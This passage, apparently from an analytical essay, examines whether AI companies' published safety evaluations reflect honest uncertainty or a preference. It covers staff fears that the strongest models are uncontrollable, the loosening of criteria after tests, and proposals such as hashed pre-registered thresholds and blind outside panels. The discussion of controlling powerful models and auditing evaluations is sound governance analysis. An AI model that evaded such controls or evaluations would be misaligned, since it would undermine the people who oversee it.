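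Staff doubts about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest such a split. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Some thought researchers could find a way to control the strongest models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

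An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also pointed to the recent delay in pretraining. Both spokespeople described what their companies are doing, and neither disputed that staff are worried.

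These two dozen sources were anonymous and made up a small share of the staff at both companies. People who talk to reporters are also probably more worried than their colleagues. Their main fear was that people can't control the models, which is a separate issue from whether a test score is above a threshold. Still, some employees are willing to be named. PBS (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic in September. He believed that both were more focused on beating their rivals than on safety.

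Researchers have preferences too. A researcher who expects to lose an argument with executives, for example, might word the results more strongly. So we can't assume the researchers are unbiased just because the executives have a commercial interest.

The two companies have discussed an option that would make their conclusions much harder to check. According to Mills, some people want to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This might be safer in some ways, but customers and rivals could no longer run their own tests on those models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no current plans to release one such model, which it calls Model 2, but already uses it heavily for its own work.

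### How to distinguish uncertainty from preference

An honest company that isn't sure about a model and a company that wants a particular answer could publish identical system cards. They would differ in what they did before and after the scores came in.

The clearest sign of a preference would be a company loosening a criterion after its model failed to meet it. Stein-Perlman gives an example that comes close. In the system card for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called its version of the LAB-Bench biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that test, without repeating the warning. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a reader who saw only the later card would have trusted the result too much.

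Companies could make this kind of change visible by publishing their criteria before testing. If they thought the criteria were too sensitive to publish, they could publish a cryptographic hash of them instead, as Anthropic did with the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. After the tests, they could show the criteria to an auditor, who would confirm that nobody had altered them. For the three new Critical biology tests, OpenAI published the thresholds and Astra's scores in the same card, so outsiders can't confirm which came first.

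The direction of the changes also matters, because honest revisions should sometimes make a threshold harder to cross and sometimes easier. Suppose a company revised nine thresholds after testing and eight of the changes moved models below the line. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least eight would move models below the line only about 2% of the time. Revisions that mostly pushed hacking results above the line would support the second view, that developers like to advertise danger. The real numbers would be hard to collect. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies don't always publish a log of the changes or explain them, and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

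Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute gives a simple explanation in Axios's *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026): "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives." But competition could weaken a commitment even when nobody prefers a particular test result, because keeping a promise puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when rivals haven't made it.

A more direct test would hold the scores fixed, as the drug researchers did. A company could give an outside panel the same results its own decision-makers saw, without the company's name or conclusion, and ask whether the model had crossed the threshold. If panels said yes much more often than companies did, the companies' preferences would be affecting their conclusions. If panels and companies split in much the same way on close cases, honest uncertainty would be the better explanation. The panel would need the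 full results, including failed attempts and details of the elicitation, because otherwise any bias in the scores would also affect its judgment.

Companies could also record internal disagreement. A system card might state who made each decision, whether the testers agreed, and what result would have changed the decision. If executives regularly overruled testers who thought a model had crossed a threshold, that would be good evidence that a preference was affecting the conclusions, even if every published score was accurate.
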